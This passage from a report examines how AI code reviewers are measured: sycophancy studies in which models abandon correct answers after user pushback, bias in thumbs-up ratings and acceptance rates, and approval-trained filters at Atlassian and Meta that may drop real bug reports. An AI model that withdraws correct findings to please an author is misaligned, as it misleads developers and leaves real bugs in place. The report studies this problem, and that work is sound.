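Fahad and colleagues told the models to treat the user's statement as an unverified claim and to list evidence from the code before giving a verdict. This reduced the share of changed answers to between 12.5% and 46%.

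Pull request descriptions often contain similar claims, such as "no change in behaviour, all tests pass". An AI reviewer that reads the description may start with the same disadvantage. The study leaves open whether larger models are as easily led by a description, because both models it tested were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

### Pushback after a finding

Dana's case is different because she objects after the reviewer has reported the bug. In the closest experiments, researchers ask a model a question, challenge its answer, and record whether the model changes it.

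In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions on which models disagreed, and challenged each model's answer with another model's answer. When the challenge only stated that the answer "should be" a different option, the models switched 84.5% of the time on average. They switched 75.7% of the time when their first answer had been correct.

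The models switched less often, in 56.1% of cases, when given a full argument for the rival answer. The wording probably explains much of this, because the requests that contained an argument also asked the model to weigh it against its own earlier analysis. When such a request contained only the rival answer, the models switched 24.1% of the time. A toolmaker could apply this by having the reviewer reassess its finding when an author objects, instead of only replying to the objection. Kim and Khashabi also found that seven of the eight models were less likely to adopt the rival answer when they judged both answers side by side than when a user argued for it in conversation.

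A changed answer can also be a correction. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) challenged eleven more recent models and compared each result with an otherwise identical conversation without the challenge. Six of the models also got arithmetic problems, which made it possible to check whether each change was from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed calculations in 15% of its replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under four of the six politely worded challenges. Of the replies with calculations, 85% to 94% ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any new work, and when the user stated a contrary opinion with some confidence, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Measuring only how often answers changed would make both models look sycophantic.

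How often a model gives way also depends on the type of objection. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answers 38 percentage points more often after a user stated the opposite opinion, but only about 5 points more often after a mild challenge that stated no opinion. A reviewer that seems steady when an author asks "are you sure?" might therefore give way when the author says "this is safe".

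Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the outcome also depends on how much a model can write before it answers again. Lee asked four small models whether they were sure of their answers, and limited some replies to 96 tokens (word fragments), which is a few sentences, and others to 1,024. With the short limit, challenges lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-4B, by 1.3 points, a difference that could be chance. With the long limit, they raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. The effect follows from a simple formula:

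change in accuracy = (share of first answers that were wrong × share of those corrected) − (share that were right × share of those abandoned)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the net gain in accuracy is 34% × 43.2% − 66% × 13.6%, or about 5.7 points. At those rates, challenges improve accuracy if fewer than 76% of the first answers are right. The same reasoning explains why GPT-5.5 did harm when it reviewed Claude's drafts. It repaired 30% of the failing programs and broke 12% of the working ones, so it would have helped only a writer whose drafts passed less than about 71% of the time. Claude's drafts passed 91% of the time.

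### From quiz answers to pull requests

Lee's formula can also be applied to review comments that authors dispute. A reviewer with the same correction and abandonment rates as Qwen3-4B would become more accurate by reconsidering these comments unless more than 76% of them were correct. The actual share of correct comments may be much lower, since an author's objection is some evidence that a comment is wrong.

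However, the formula gives every mistake equal weight. If dropping a correct bug report does ten times as much harm as keeping a false alarm, the threshold falls from 76% to about 24%. A reviewer might then do better to keep its finding unless the author gives a reason it can verify.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to a dispute over code. Five models judged whether a code change met each of its requirements, then reconsidered after a user complained without naming a case that failed. They reversed 12.2% of their judgements that a requirement had been met (744 of 6,074), although the complaint was mistaken. When the models first recorded their judgements in a checklist and then followed a rule about when to revise them, they reversed only 1 of 6,130. Without the checklist, the rule did not work, because the models had to judge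 the code afresh after reading the complaint.

In that experiment, the user criticized working code, so a model that gave way reported a fault that wasn't there. In pull requests, developers usually defend their code, and a reviewer that gives way withdraws a report of a fault that may be real. A model that gives way to criticism of code may well give way to a defense of it too, but the experiment did not test this.

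Dana's objection is also harder to assess than a flat contradiction because it combines a true statement about an outside system with a mistaken conclusion about her own code. The reviewer may be unable to look up how the payment company's system behaves, and an author often does know something that makes a comment wrong. None of these experiments measures how often a reviewer withdraws a correct comment after an author defends a real bug with a plausible explanation.

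Such disputes probably involve only a small share of comments, because the written rejections that Lin and colleagues analysed amount to roughly 5% of all the CodeRabbit comments they collected. Giving way could matter despite this small share, since most of the rejected comments concerned functional problems.

### Why giving way can look like an improvement

Suppose Dana objects to a comment, and the reviewer says she is right and withdraws it. She has no reason to vote it down, Tom doesn't join the discussion, and she merges that afternoon instead of the next day. If the reviewer instead explained why her requests still lacked a shared number, it would prolong the argument and might annoy her, even if it eventually convinced her. The first reply would do better on most of the quick signals.

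Acceptance rates can also favour a reviewer that gives way, depending on how the tool's maker counts withdrawn comments. In an invented example, two reviewers each post 100 comments. Authors accept 50 without argument, ignore 30 and dispute 20. Of the disputed comments, 15 are wrong and 5 identify real bugs. One reviewer withdraws all 20. The other checks each one, withdraws the 15 that are wrong and defends the other 5, and authors eventually fix 2 of those bugs.

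| | Withdraws every disputed comment | Withdraws only wrong comments |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonged disputes | 0 | 5 |
| Comments accepted | 50 | 52 |
| Acceptance rate, all comments counted | 50% | 52% |
| Acceptance rate, withdrawn comments left out | 62.5% (50 of 80) | 61.2% (52 of 85) |
| Disputed bugs fixed | 0 | 2 |

If the maker leaves out withdrawn comments, the reviewer that always gives way has the higher acceptance rate and no prolonged disputes, but developers fix two fewer bugs. If the maker counts all comments, that reviewer has the lower acceptance rate but still no prolonged disputes. A maker could easily justify leaving out withdrawn comments, since withdrawing a comment looks like admitting it was a mistake, and in this example it usually was.

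None of these studies measured how developers rate a reviewer that gives way, so the effect on ratings is a prediction. Some developers might trust a reviewer less if it drops every finding at the first objection. But developers give their ratings within hours or days, and they may not learn for months that a withdrawn comment was correct. A tool's maker could detect wrongly withdrawn comments sooner by planting known bugs in test pull requests, having someone object to both correct and incorrect comments, and counting how many of each the reviewer withdraws.

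## Ratings, satisfaction surveys and friction between people

Toolmakers can also ask developers what they think of an AI reviewer through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, an option to mark a comment as incorrect, or surveys. All of these collect opinions only from people who choose to answer.

### Who clicks the thumbs

Wong, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on Code Quality Score*, describe a reviewer that Meta has rolled out to more than 5,000 engineers. It comments on maintainability problems such as duplicated logic, and the team has left security problems for later. Engineers rate its comments with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and about 60% of each week's ratings are thumbs up, with a confidence interval of ±10 percentage points. Meta also used developers' ratings as part of the training data for one of the tool's filters.

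An interval that wide suggests very few clicks, roughly 90 a week if it is a standard 95% interval and every click is an independent opinion. At that volume, Meta would need about four months of clicks on each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65%. If a few engineers made many of the clicks, the total could be higher, but it would still represent few independent opinions.

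The interval also covers only chance. It makes no allowance for differences between the people who click and the people who don't. If h is the share of comments that readers find helpful, u is the chance that a satisfied reader clicks thumbs up, and d is the chance that a dissatisfied reader clicks thumbs down, then:

share of clicks that are positive = (h × u) ÷ (h × u + (1 − h) × d)

The share of positive votes equals the share of satisfied readers only if satisfied and dissatisfied readers are equally likely to vote. The two shares would differ if, for example, a tool got worse over six months and annoyed developers stopped voting.

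| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Comments that readers find helpful | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs up from satisfied readers | 120 (2%) | 80 (2%) |
| Thumbs down from dissatisfied readers | 200 (5%) | 30 (0.5%) |
| Share of clicks that are positive | 37.5% | 73% |

The rating nearly doubles while the share of helpful comments falls by a third. Collecting more clicks of the same kind would only make the tool's maker more confident in the wrong conclusion.

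At Beko, a home-appliance company, Cihan and colleagues asked each pull request's author to rate the AI reviewer's comments from zero to five. They received ratings for only 38 of the 1,568 pull requests the tool had reviewed, with an average of 3.46. Only ten people also filled in a short survey about the comments, and eight of them gave the comments the top mark for how agreeable they were. The researchers suspect that dissatisfied developers were less willing to make the extra effort to respond.

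The ratings also conflict with Beko's acceptance rates. The tool's average rating was highest in Project 1, at 4.04, but authors there labelled only 55% of its comments "Resolved". In Project 3, authors labelled 90% "Resolved" but gave the tool an average rating of 3.00. With only 38 ratings across three projects, chance could explain the reversal, but it is still some reason not to treat the two measures as interchangeable.

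Reactions to human reviewers' comments can also be a poor measure of how useful the comments are. *Characterizing the Usefulness of Code Review Comments in Scientific Software* (Ahmed and Eisty, 2026) compared emoji reactions with the usefulness of comments in open-source scientific projects. Negative emojis correlated only very weakly with comments that weren't useful, and the results for positive emojis were mixed.

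Even a complete set of ratings would not show which issues the tool failed to find. When Wong and colleagues tested Meta's full system on about 80 code changes, its precision was 78.2% and its recall was 1.2%. Their other results imply that the test contained about 190 known issues, so the system found two or three of them and posted about three comments per run. Three commercial models had proposed the issues in the test, which probably put Meta's tool at a disadvantage, but its recall would still be low even if it were several times higher.

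Wong and colleagues justify the tradeoff by saying that developers "are fine with" a system that doesn't identify every issue. That may be true for maintainability advice, since a missed remark about duplicated logic rarely causes an emergency, but it would be a worrying standard for bugs.

### Findings that nobody marks as wrong

Anthropic sells a reviewer called Code Review for Claude Code, which uses several AI agents to look for bugs in each pull request. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* quotes the company's claim that, among its own engineers, "less than 1% of findings are marked incorrect". This sounds like a precision above 99%, but a wrong finding enters the count only if an engineer recognises the mistake and then marks it:

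share marked incorrect = share that are wrong × share of those that engineers recognise as wrong × share of those that they mark

The formula leaves out correct findings that engineers mark as incorrect, as Dana did with the double refund warning. Two hypothetical tools illustrate how poorly the result measures accuracy.

| | Accurate tool | Inaccurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that are wrong | 1% | 20% |
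| Wrong findings that engineers recognise | 90% | 50% |
| Recognised mistakes that engineers mark | 90% | 8% |
| Findings marked incorrect | 0.8% | 0.8% |

An engineer who leaves a finding unmarked may have fixed the bug, skipped the finding, or closed the thread without giving a reason. In the worst case, the engineer believed a wrong finding and changed working code. One developer described this to Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a study of a large software company. The developer said the AI reviewer had posted comments that looked plausible but made no sense, and that people introduced problems by following them.

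In a survey at that company, 45% of the developers who answered the question said that authors don't engage with AI comments at least half the time.

Rejection rates look very different when developers have to respond. Beko required developers to label every comment before merging, and they chose "Won't fix", the label for faulty or unworkable suggestions, for 21.3% of comments. Some of the gap between this figure and Anthropic's could easily come from the labelling rule. The gap doesn't show that Anthropic's figure is misleading, though, because its tool is much newer and may well be far more accurate than Beko's.

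The claim deserves some weight. ITPro reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the tool. The tool reports problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. It therefore posts too many comments for low volume to explain the few complaints, and more engineers would presumably object if many of its findings were obvious nonsense.

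Anthropic could estimate how often unmarked findings are wrong with fairly little effort by having engineers check a random sample against the code. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, the true error rate would very probably be below 1%.

### What developers report in surveys

Surveys can cover missed bugs and workload, which thumbs buttons cannot capture. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. On speed, 68% said their reviews had become faster and 11% said they had become slower.

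Yet 54% also said that AI comments miss some important issues at least half the time, which was the most frequent complaint about AI review. And 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. These answers are compatible with the 78%, since a tool can improve a review and still miss serious problems. They also suggest that developers worry more about missed issues than Meta assumes, although developers can only report the misses they know about.

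The survey gives little support to the idea that AI review relieves overloaded reviewers. Of the developers who could compare, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Newman and colleagues tested whether developers had less difficulty keeping up if they used AI for review, used it more often, had seen AI comments, or saw them more often. None of these was associated with less difficulty, and personally using AI for review was associated with slightly more (a correlation of 0.16).

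This doesn't show that the tools fail to save time, because the most overloaded people may adopt AI first and still have above-average workloads after it helps them. One interviewee built a review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews. Few respondents had no exposure to AI review, which also makes comparison harder.

The survey also can't show whether the people who felt faster found the workload manageable, because the researchers divided respondents into two groups and asked one about difficulty keeping up and the other about AI's effect on quality and speed. About 9% of invited developers responded, so the non-response problem applies here too, although the sample is far larger than Beko's.

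Developers' opinions about speed can also differ from measured times. In a separate survey of 22 practitioners at Beko, ten thought the AI reviewer had sped up development and three thought it had slowed it down. The average pull request actually took longer to close, though some respondents may have been thinking of coding time, or of the one project where pull requests did close faster. Fourteen of the 22 reported a minor improvement in code quality, but nobody checked this against defect data.

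At the telecoms company Ericsson, expert developers were less enthusiastic. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) asked eight of them to comment on AI reviews of ten pieces of code. They made six positive remarks, eight neutral and ten negative. The positive remarks included praise for suggestions about meaningful variable names. The negative ones were about reviews that were irrelevant, completely incorrect or, in some cases, long-winded.

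Ramesh and colleagues also planted bugs in 15 code samples, and the model found bugs in every one. But the bugs were easy, and when nine developers tried the tool for 15 days, only four said it saved them time. The models are now several generations old, so the scores matter less than the general finding that a tool can pass a simple bug-finding test and still leave developers unimpressed. Experts who reject inaccurate bug reports may still welcome suggestions for better variable names.

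### Valuing bug reports and accepting them

Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers*, ran the survey that ranked functional defects as the most useful type of comment. They sorted 2,500 comments from Nova, a large open-source project, and obtained 160 usable responses. The comments came from people. These are some of the scores and frequencies, as Nguyen and colleagues reprint them for a set of 1,828 comments:

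| Type of comment | Usefulness (out of 5) | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect functionality | 4.38 | 0.65% |
| Validation of input | 4.16 | 4.92% |
| Logic | 4.11 | 3% |
| Interaction with other software | 4.10 | 1.6% |
| A different algorithm or data structure | 4.00 | 11% |
| Code organisation | 3.68 | 10% |
| Timing | 3.50 | 0.21% |
| Naming | 3.43 | 4.15% |
| Layout | 2.92 | 4% |

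Four of the top five types are functional. Timing is also functional, but it scores barely higher than naming, even though timing errors can be serious and hard to find. Only four comments in the sample concerned timing, so respondents may have had little experience with such comments.

Developers in the survey valued functional comments most, but studies find that developers accept them no more often than evolvability comments, and sometimes less often. One reason for this difference is that survey respondents didn't have to judge whether a bug report was true. Turzo and Bosu put false positives in a separate category with no usefulness score.

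A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a real functional defect is worth 4.38, a false alarm is worth the minimum score of 1, and comments about naming are always valid and worth 3.43. The average bug report is then worth more than the average naming comment only if at least 72% of bug reports are correct:

4.38 × 0.72 + 1 × 0.28 ≈ 3.43

Developers rejected as invalid 35% of the CodeRabbit functional comments they answered in writing. If that rate were typical of AI reviewers, a developer who values a real bug report more than a suggested rename could still get more value, on average, from the tool's suggested renames, because many of its bug reports would be invalid.

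Developers also weigh effort and wording, which a ranking of comment types leaves out. Turzo and Bosu found that a comment's usefulness depends on how polite and understandable it is, as well as on its technical content. In a survey reported in *Demystifying Code Snippets in Code Reviews* (2023), developers said they declined reviewers' suggestions mainly because they had a different opinion or the suggestion was flawed.

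The comments that developers value most are so rare that a reviewer could stop making them and its satisfaction score, averaged over comments, would barely change. Across all the functional and refactoring comments in the Nova sample, the average usefulness score works out at 3.77. Without the 12 comments about missing or incorrect functionality, which developers value most, it would be 3.76.

Before AI reviewers became common, Turzo and Bosu criticised earlier research for sorting comments only into "useful" and "not useful", which puts a suggestion to rename a variable in the same category as a report of a critical defect. They warned that because most comments concern minor matters, recommendations based on such research are "prone to amplifying trivial issues".

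### Hostility and warranted disagreement

Review friction (the delay, extra discussion and conflict that review causes) also affects satisfaction. In *Detecting Interpersonal Conflict in Issues and Code Review*, Qiu, Vasilescu and colleagues link toxic language and unnecessary pushback to stress and staff turnover. HASEL, a research group at the University of Auckland, gives examples that developers have reported, including sarcasm, judgmental questions and comments containing only negative emojis.

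In the best-known research on this, Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020) combined developer surveys with review logs at Google to learn how common negative experiences were and whether they could be detected from the logs. Among 1,317 developers, such experiences were relatively rare but had negative consequences.

Murphy-Hill (2022), in *Using research to make code review more equitable*, defines pushback as "the perception of unnecessary interpersonal conflict" while a reviewer is blocking a change. Google researchers found that the amount of pushback code authors receive varies with their gender, race or ethnicity, and age, and estimated that the excess pushback takes up more than 1,000 engineer hours a day.

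This definition covers only unnecessary conflict. A reviewer who blocks a change because it would refund customers twice, and explains why, causes conflict that the team needs. Developers interviewed for *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) described both positive and negative consequences of conflict, and some dealt with it by writing longer explanations. One respondent in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* said disagreements sometimes end in "a converged solution" and sometimes in a compromise. Another said dry comments can seem negative even when the reviewer means no harm.

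A review log doesn't record whether a conflict was necessary. Google's metrics caught most of the reviews that code authors experienced as pushback, but they also flagged many others. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reviews involve needless hostility, and a metric flags 18 of them along with 102 ordinary disagreements. The metric catches 90% of the hostile reviews, but 85% of the reviews it flags are ordinary disagreements. The Google researchers suggested using such metrics to highlight conversations that might benefit from a second look, where a false alarm does little harm. If the same metric were used to score an AI reviewer, most of the penalties would be for ordinary disagreements.

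Dana and Tom's discussion of the double refund would probably count against the reviewer on any such score, although nobody was rude. A maker trying to lower friction could make the warning clearer and more polite, which might help Dana see the bug. Or it could stop posting warnings that authors tend to dispute, which would lower friction more reliably but leave the bug in place.

To tell these apart, a tool's maker could ask developers separately whether a comment was respectful and whether it was correct, then have someone check a sample of disputed comments against the code. A team can also change the tone of comments without dropping any findings. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 26% of respondents had adjusted the length, tone or format of AI comments, or seen others do so.

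AI may even reduce friction between authors and reviewers. In the same survey, 31% agreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally, while 12% disagreed. One interviewee said that a reviewer can now tell the author that "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me". This is a benefit if it makes awkward bugs easier to raise, though it could also make them easier to dismiss.

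### Whether the tool stays in use

Satisfaction is more useful for predicting whether developers will keep using a tool. One developer told Newman et al. that he had let a review bot post automatically until colleagues complained that it was too verbose. He now runs it privately and sorts through the results himself. In the survey, 11% of respondents had scaled back AI review because of negative feedback or had seen others do so. Early impressions can also last. Another interviewee said people were likely to ignore the company's review bot because its first versions had been so noisy.

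Ericsson's small trial is consistent with this, since only two of the nine developers used the tool regularly and two used it just once. None of these studies measured satisfaction and then tracked whether the same teams kept the tool, so the link between satisfaction and continued use is plausible but not well tested.

How long a team keeps using a tool can matter more than how many bugs it finds each month. In a hypothetical comparison, one AI reviewer leads developers to fix 15 bugs a month, but the team switches it off after two months, for a total of 30 fixes. Another makes fewer comments and leads to only five fixes a month, but the team keeps it on for a year and fixes 60 bugs. A maker who ignored satisfaction and compared only monthly fixes would choose the first tool, even though the second led to twice as many fixes.

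But once developers are satisfied enough to keep using a tool, a higher satisfaction score adds little in this respect. A maker could set a minimum satisfaction score and, among the versions that meet it, choose the one that finds the most real defects. Without the second test, developers could keep using a polite tool for years even if it finds almost no defects.

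## What happened when tools were tuned to developer approval

Atlassian, Meta and a group of researchers studying CodeRabbit have each trained a model to predict whether developers will approve of a review comment. A tool can then hold back comments that developers would probably reject. None of the three has published a count of the real bugs that go unreported as a result, but they have described what the filters learn from and given some idea of how well they work. Makers of older bug-finding tools also faced pressure to win developers' approval, and some have described what they gave up.

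### Atlassian's comment ranker

The last of RovoDev's three models, which Atlassian calls its comment ranker, removes comments that are unlikely to lead to a code change. Atlassian built it to replace several simpler filters, which the company says improved precision but reduced recall. One of these filters used a language model to sort draft comments into categories and posted only certain categories, much like the filter in the invented example of reviewer B.

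The ranker works as follows:

1. When a developer opens a pull request, a general-purpose language model drafts comments from the code change, the pull request's title and description, and the linked task in Jira.
2. The ranker reads the text of each draft and gives it a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the chance that the author will change the commented line.
3. RovoDev posts the drafts that score above a threshold. Atlassian sets the threshold by A/B testing, which means giving different users different versions and comparing the results.
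4. Atlassian records whether the author changed the line and uses the records to retrain the ranker.

The ranker is a version of ModernBERT, a small open model suited to classifying text. Atlassian trained it to predict whether the code's author would change the line a comment was about, using more than 53,000 labelled comments from its own code repositories. Atlassian tested the ranker on comments it had set aside, but has not published the accuracy.

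Atlassian calls the labels "ground truth" and counts a comment that the author ignored as a useful negative example. But an unchanged line gets the same label whether the comment was wrong, the author fixed the problem in another file, or the author didn't believe a correct bug report. Dana happened to edit the line under the double refund warning, so her case would enter the training data as a success. If she had left the line alone, her case would have trained the ranker to score such warnings slightly lower.

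The ranker also can't check a comment against the code, because its only input is the comment. A warning that a second request may pay a customer twice is correct for Dana's code but wrong for code whose requests already share a number. If the two warnings are worded the same, they get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. The ranker can still learn that vague comments rarely lead to changes, but if most warnings on a topic are wrong, it will tend to drop the correct ones too.

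RovoDev also has a separate factual check, which compares comments with the code. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues switched off each check in turn and found that the ranker raised the share of comments matching a human reviewer's in location and meaning by 15 percentage points, while the factual check made little difference. They recommend that toolmakers prioritize checks like the ranker. However, the test measured resemblance to human comments, so it could miss the benefit of removing false claims. The 15-point gain is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that, with both checks on, only 4% of comments matched a human one.

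### A higher rate, and a fall on new repositories

Atlassian says the ranker helped raise the code resolution rate to between 40% and 45%, close to its figure of about 45% for human comments, and that "coverage" stayed at a similar level. Coverage matters because a toolmaker can raise the rate simply by posting fewer comments. Suppose a tool drafts 100 comments, of which 20 have a 60% chance of being resolved, 30 have a 40% chance and 50 have a 10% chance. Posting only the top 20 instead of all 100 would raise the expected resolution rate from 29% to 60%, but would cut the expected number of resolved comments from 29 to 12.

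| Threshold | Comments posted | Comments followed by a change | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 50 | 24 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 60% |

An A/B test judged only by the resolution rate would favour the strictest threshold. Atlassian presumably weighed coverage as well, and steady coverage suggests that the rate didn't rise just because the tool commented less. But Atlassian doesn't report the rate from before the ranker was added, so the size of the gain is unknown. Coverage also doesn't show which comments the ranker held back.

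The rate stayed steady when Atlassian replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that drafts comments, even within categories such as bugs and readability. Atlassian takes this as a sign that the ranker adapts well to new models. It also shows a limit of the measure, because a filter that posts only comments it predicts are likely to lead to a code change will keep the rate fairly steady whatever the drafting model writes. The rate might not have moved even if the new model had found twice as many real bugs.

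Atlassian trained the first version of the ranker on about 10,000 comments from a limited set of repositories. When it turned the reviewer on in all its repositories, the resolution rate fell from about 40% to about 33%. The rate returned to about 40% after Atlassian retrained the ranker on a larger dataset.

Atlassian treats the fall as ordinary "data drift". The fall probably also means the ranker had partly learned the habits of the first teams, since whether a comment leads to an edit depends on who reads it, even though its correctness doesn't. Alternatively, the drafts may have been less accurate in the new repositories, or developers there may have ignored an unfamiliar tool at first.

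Retraining is also subject to the selective labels problem. Most of the roughly 43,000 additional comments had presumably passed the first version of the ranker, so Atlassian gained few new labels for the kinds of comment that version tended to withhold. If the first version underrated warnings about timing errors, for example, the new data would do little to correct that.

The ranker clearly hasn't stopped RovoDev from reporting bugs, since Goldman and colleagues found that bug reports make up a larger share of its comments than of human reviewers' comments. It is still unknown how many correct bug reports RovoDev drafts and then discards.

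### Praise for less friction

Users told Atlassian that the reviewer "catches parts that are easy for humans to miss", and one customer preferred it to CodeRabbit because it was "ambient, controlled and careful" and didn't overload the team. Atlassian singles out praise for the tool for "removing human emotion from reviews, reducing interpersonal friction" and making feedback feel more neutral.

The tool may really reduce friction, but developers would give the same praise to a filter that removed the comments they dispute. Atlassian chose which remarks to quote, so the quotes are weak evidence for either explanation.

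Atlassian could keep the drafts that the ranker discards. Engineers could then check a random sample of the discarded bug reports against the code, without seeing the scores, and note how serious each real bug was. If 18 of 300 were correct and the ranker discarded 10,000 bug reports a month, it would be withholding about 600 correct reports a month, or roughly 400 to 900 allowing for chance. The same check on posted comments would show whether high-scoring bug reports are more accurate.

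ByteDance ran a similar check by measuring how many defects its filter discarded. An easier check would be to look for later bug fixes on lines where the ranker had discarded a comment.

### Predicting which comments developers will reject

Lin and colleagues tried to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject in their replies. They trained small models on 30,776 comments with labels from GPT-5.1, and tested them on 297 comments that they had labelled by hand. The best model, Qwen3-4B, read both the comment and the code change. It identified 87% of the comments that developers rejected, and 68% of its predictions of rejection were right. The F1 score combines these two figures:

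F1 = 2 × 0.68 × 0.87 ÷ (0.68 + 0.87) ≈ 76%

This is less impressive than it looks, because developers rejected 56.3% of the comments in the full dataset. At that rate, a rule that always predicts rejection would have an F1 score of 72%. The paper doesn't give the rejection rate for the test sample, but its other results imply a slightly lower one, which would lower the rule's score to about 70%.

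ModernBERT, the kind of model behind Atlassian's ranker, scored only 66% to 68%. It seems to have predicted rejection for nearly every comment, and was right 51% to 53% of the time. Atlassian's ranker may do much better, since it had more training data, all from one company, and predicted line changes instead of written replies. Still, this result is a good reason to want Atlassian's accuracy figures.

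Lin and colleagues suggest using such a model as a "quality gate" that stops comments before developers see them. Applying the best model's results to 1,000 comments, assuming developers reject them at the overall rate, gives a rough estimate of the effect.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Comments shown | 1,000 | 280 |
| Rejected | 563 | 73 |
| Accepted or discussed | 437 | 207 |
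| Share rejected | 56% | 26% |

The gate would halve the rejection rate but withhold about half of the comments that developers accepted or discussed. Developers agreed that 42% of the comments they rejected were valid. If the gate withholds valid and invalid rejected comments at the same rate, about three in five withheld comments would be ones that no developer had called invalid.

Some of those comments, such as suggestions for a tidier design that the developer doesn't want, would be no great loss. A team swamped with comments might accept losing some useful ones to get fewer overall, especially if the tool posts few reports of serious bugs. But Lin and colleagues also had the labels to train a narrower gate that predicts only whether a developer will call a comment invalid. It would be less likely to drop bug reports that developers believe but decline to act on. It would still tend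 to drop reports like the double refund warning, because Dana thought that warning was wrong.

### Meta's judge

Atlassian says its engineers rarely click the thumbs buttons, so line changes provide more training data. Meta collected fewer but more detailed reactions for its Code Quality Score tool, which comments on maintainability. In a beta test covering about 1,500 code changes, Wong and colleagues asked developers to click thumbs up or down on each issue the tool raised and to write a short critique. They removed the poorer critiques and trained a Llama model to write critiques like those that remained and to score each issue. Unlike Atlassian's ranker, this model takes the code change as input.

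The researchers tested the judge on 200 reviews, half with a thumbs up and half with a thumbs down. It predicted the developer's vote correctly 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the same model without the extra training. Guessing would score 50%. With only 200 reviews, the six-point improvement could be due to chance.

An accuracy of 62% and an F1 score of 76% aren't directly comparable. On a test sample with equal numbers of rejected and other comments, the CodeRabbit predictor would be right roughly 67% to 71% of the time. Both models therefore do somewhat better than guessing but make many mistakes. A filter using such weak predictions has to discard many good comments to remove most of the unwanted ones.

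Meta's results show that tuning a tool to developer approval can have a serious downside. The researchers compared the tool's output with known issues in about 80 code changes, before and after adding the judge and a set of hand-written rules. They also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both roles.

| System | Share of reported issues that matched a known one | Share of known issues found |
|---|---|---|
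| Meta's drafting model alone | 13.5% | 9.3% |
| Meta's drafting model with its judge and rules | 78.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude alone | 30.4% | 30.6% |
| Claude as drafter and judge, with rules | 51.6% | 11.5% |

Meta's filter cut unmatched issues from about 113 to fewer than one per run, but it also removed about seven in eight of the known issues that the drafting model had found. Claude's filter let through more unmatched issues but kept more than a third of the known ones. The test favours Claude, because Claude helped propose the issues for it. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the judge from that of the rules, so developers' ratings may have caused only part of the loss of known issues.

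Meta also used the judge to train the drafting model. It collected 8,400 pairs of draft comments on the same kind of issue in which the judge scored one draft much higher, and trained the model to favour that draft. The share of reported issues that matched a known one rose from 11.1% to 13.5%, and the share of known issues found rose from 7.6% to 9.3%. The second gain is only about three more issues per run, but it shows that training on developer approval doesn't always make a reviewer miss more.

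### Coverity's abandoned checks

The problem is older than language models. Static analysis tools look for bugs by examining code without running it, usually by applying fixed rules. In the 2000s, Coverity sold one of the best-known static analysis tools, and its staff often watched potential customers react to the results.

Developers often labelled reports they didn't understand as false alarms. One dismissed a report of memory corruption, saying the two pieces of data were next to each other in memory. Another wrongly insisted that the language standard lets a program write one place past the end of an array. Coverity's staff found that arguing with such customers reliably lost the sale.

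Coverity responded by dropping some analyses altogether. For many years, it stopped checking for concurrency errors, a serious kind of bug in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. These errors weren't especially hard to find, but they were hard to explain to many users, and developers would not accept the reports.

Coverity had sensible reasons for abandoning the checks. When more than about 30% of reports were false alarms, people began to ignore the tool and missed the real bugs it reported. They then trusted it less and became quicker to dismiss complicated reports, including correct ones. A report that nobody understands also rarely leads to a fix. Coverity gave no count of the bugs that the abandoned checks would have caught, so it is impossible to say whether the decision was right.

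Coverity decided to stop checking for concurrency errors, so it knew what it had dropped, and a customer could ask about it. A learned filter such as Atlassian's ranker evaluates each comment separately, so it could stop passing on most reports of some kind of bug without anyone deciding that it should.

### Google's "effective false positives"

*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues) describes a Google platform that runs many static analysis tools and posts their results during code review. The paper defines an "effective false positive" as any report that a developer chooses not to act on. Google aims to keep the rate below 10% for results shown in review, and reserves the right to switch off an analysis that annoys developers.

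Google's definition of an effective false positive includes a report of a real fault that the developer ignored because they didn't understand it, so the double refund warning would count as one. A report of a bug that isn't there doesn't count if the developer makes the suggested change because it makes the code easier to read. Sadowski and colleagues note that developers often accept findings about readability and documentation, especially when they come with a suggested improvement.

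Google had already tried several commercial and open-source analysis tools, but developers stopped using most of them because of false alarms, slow results or awkward extra steps. FindBugs was the most successful of them, yet only 35 developers ran its command-line version in 2014, and 20 of those ran it only once.

Pressure for approval also improved some tools without removing any checks. Of the complaints that developers filed through Tricorder about one analysis, 75% came from misreading its message, and its makers fixed these by rewording the message or linking to an explanation. Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google* describes Tricorder's "Not useful" and "Please fix" buttons and lists the criteria for a new check, which must be easy to understand and act on, stay under the 10% limit, and have the potential to significantly affect code quality. The last criterion accounts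 for importance, which an acceptance rate alone does not measure.

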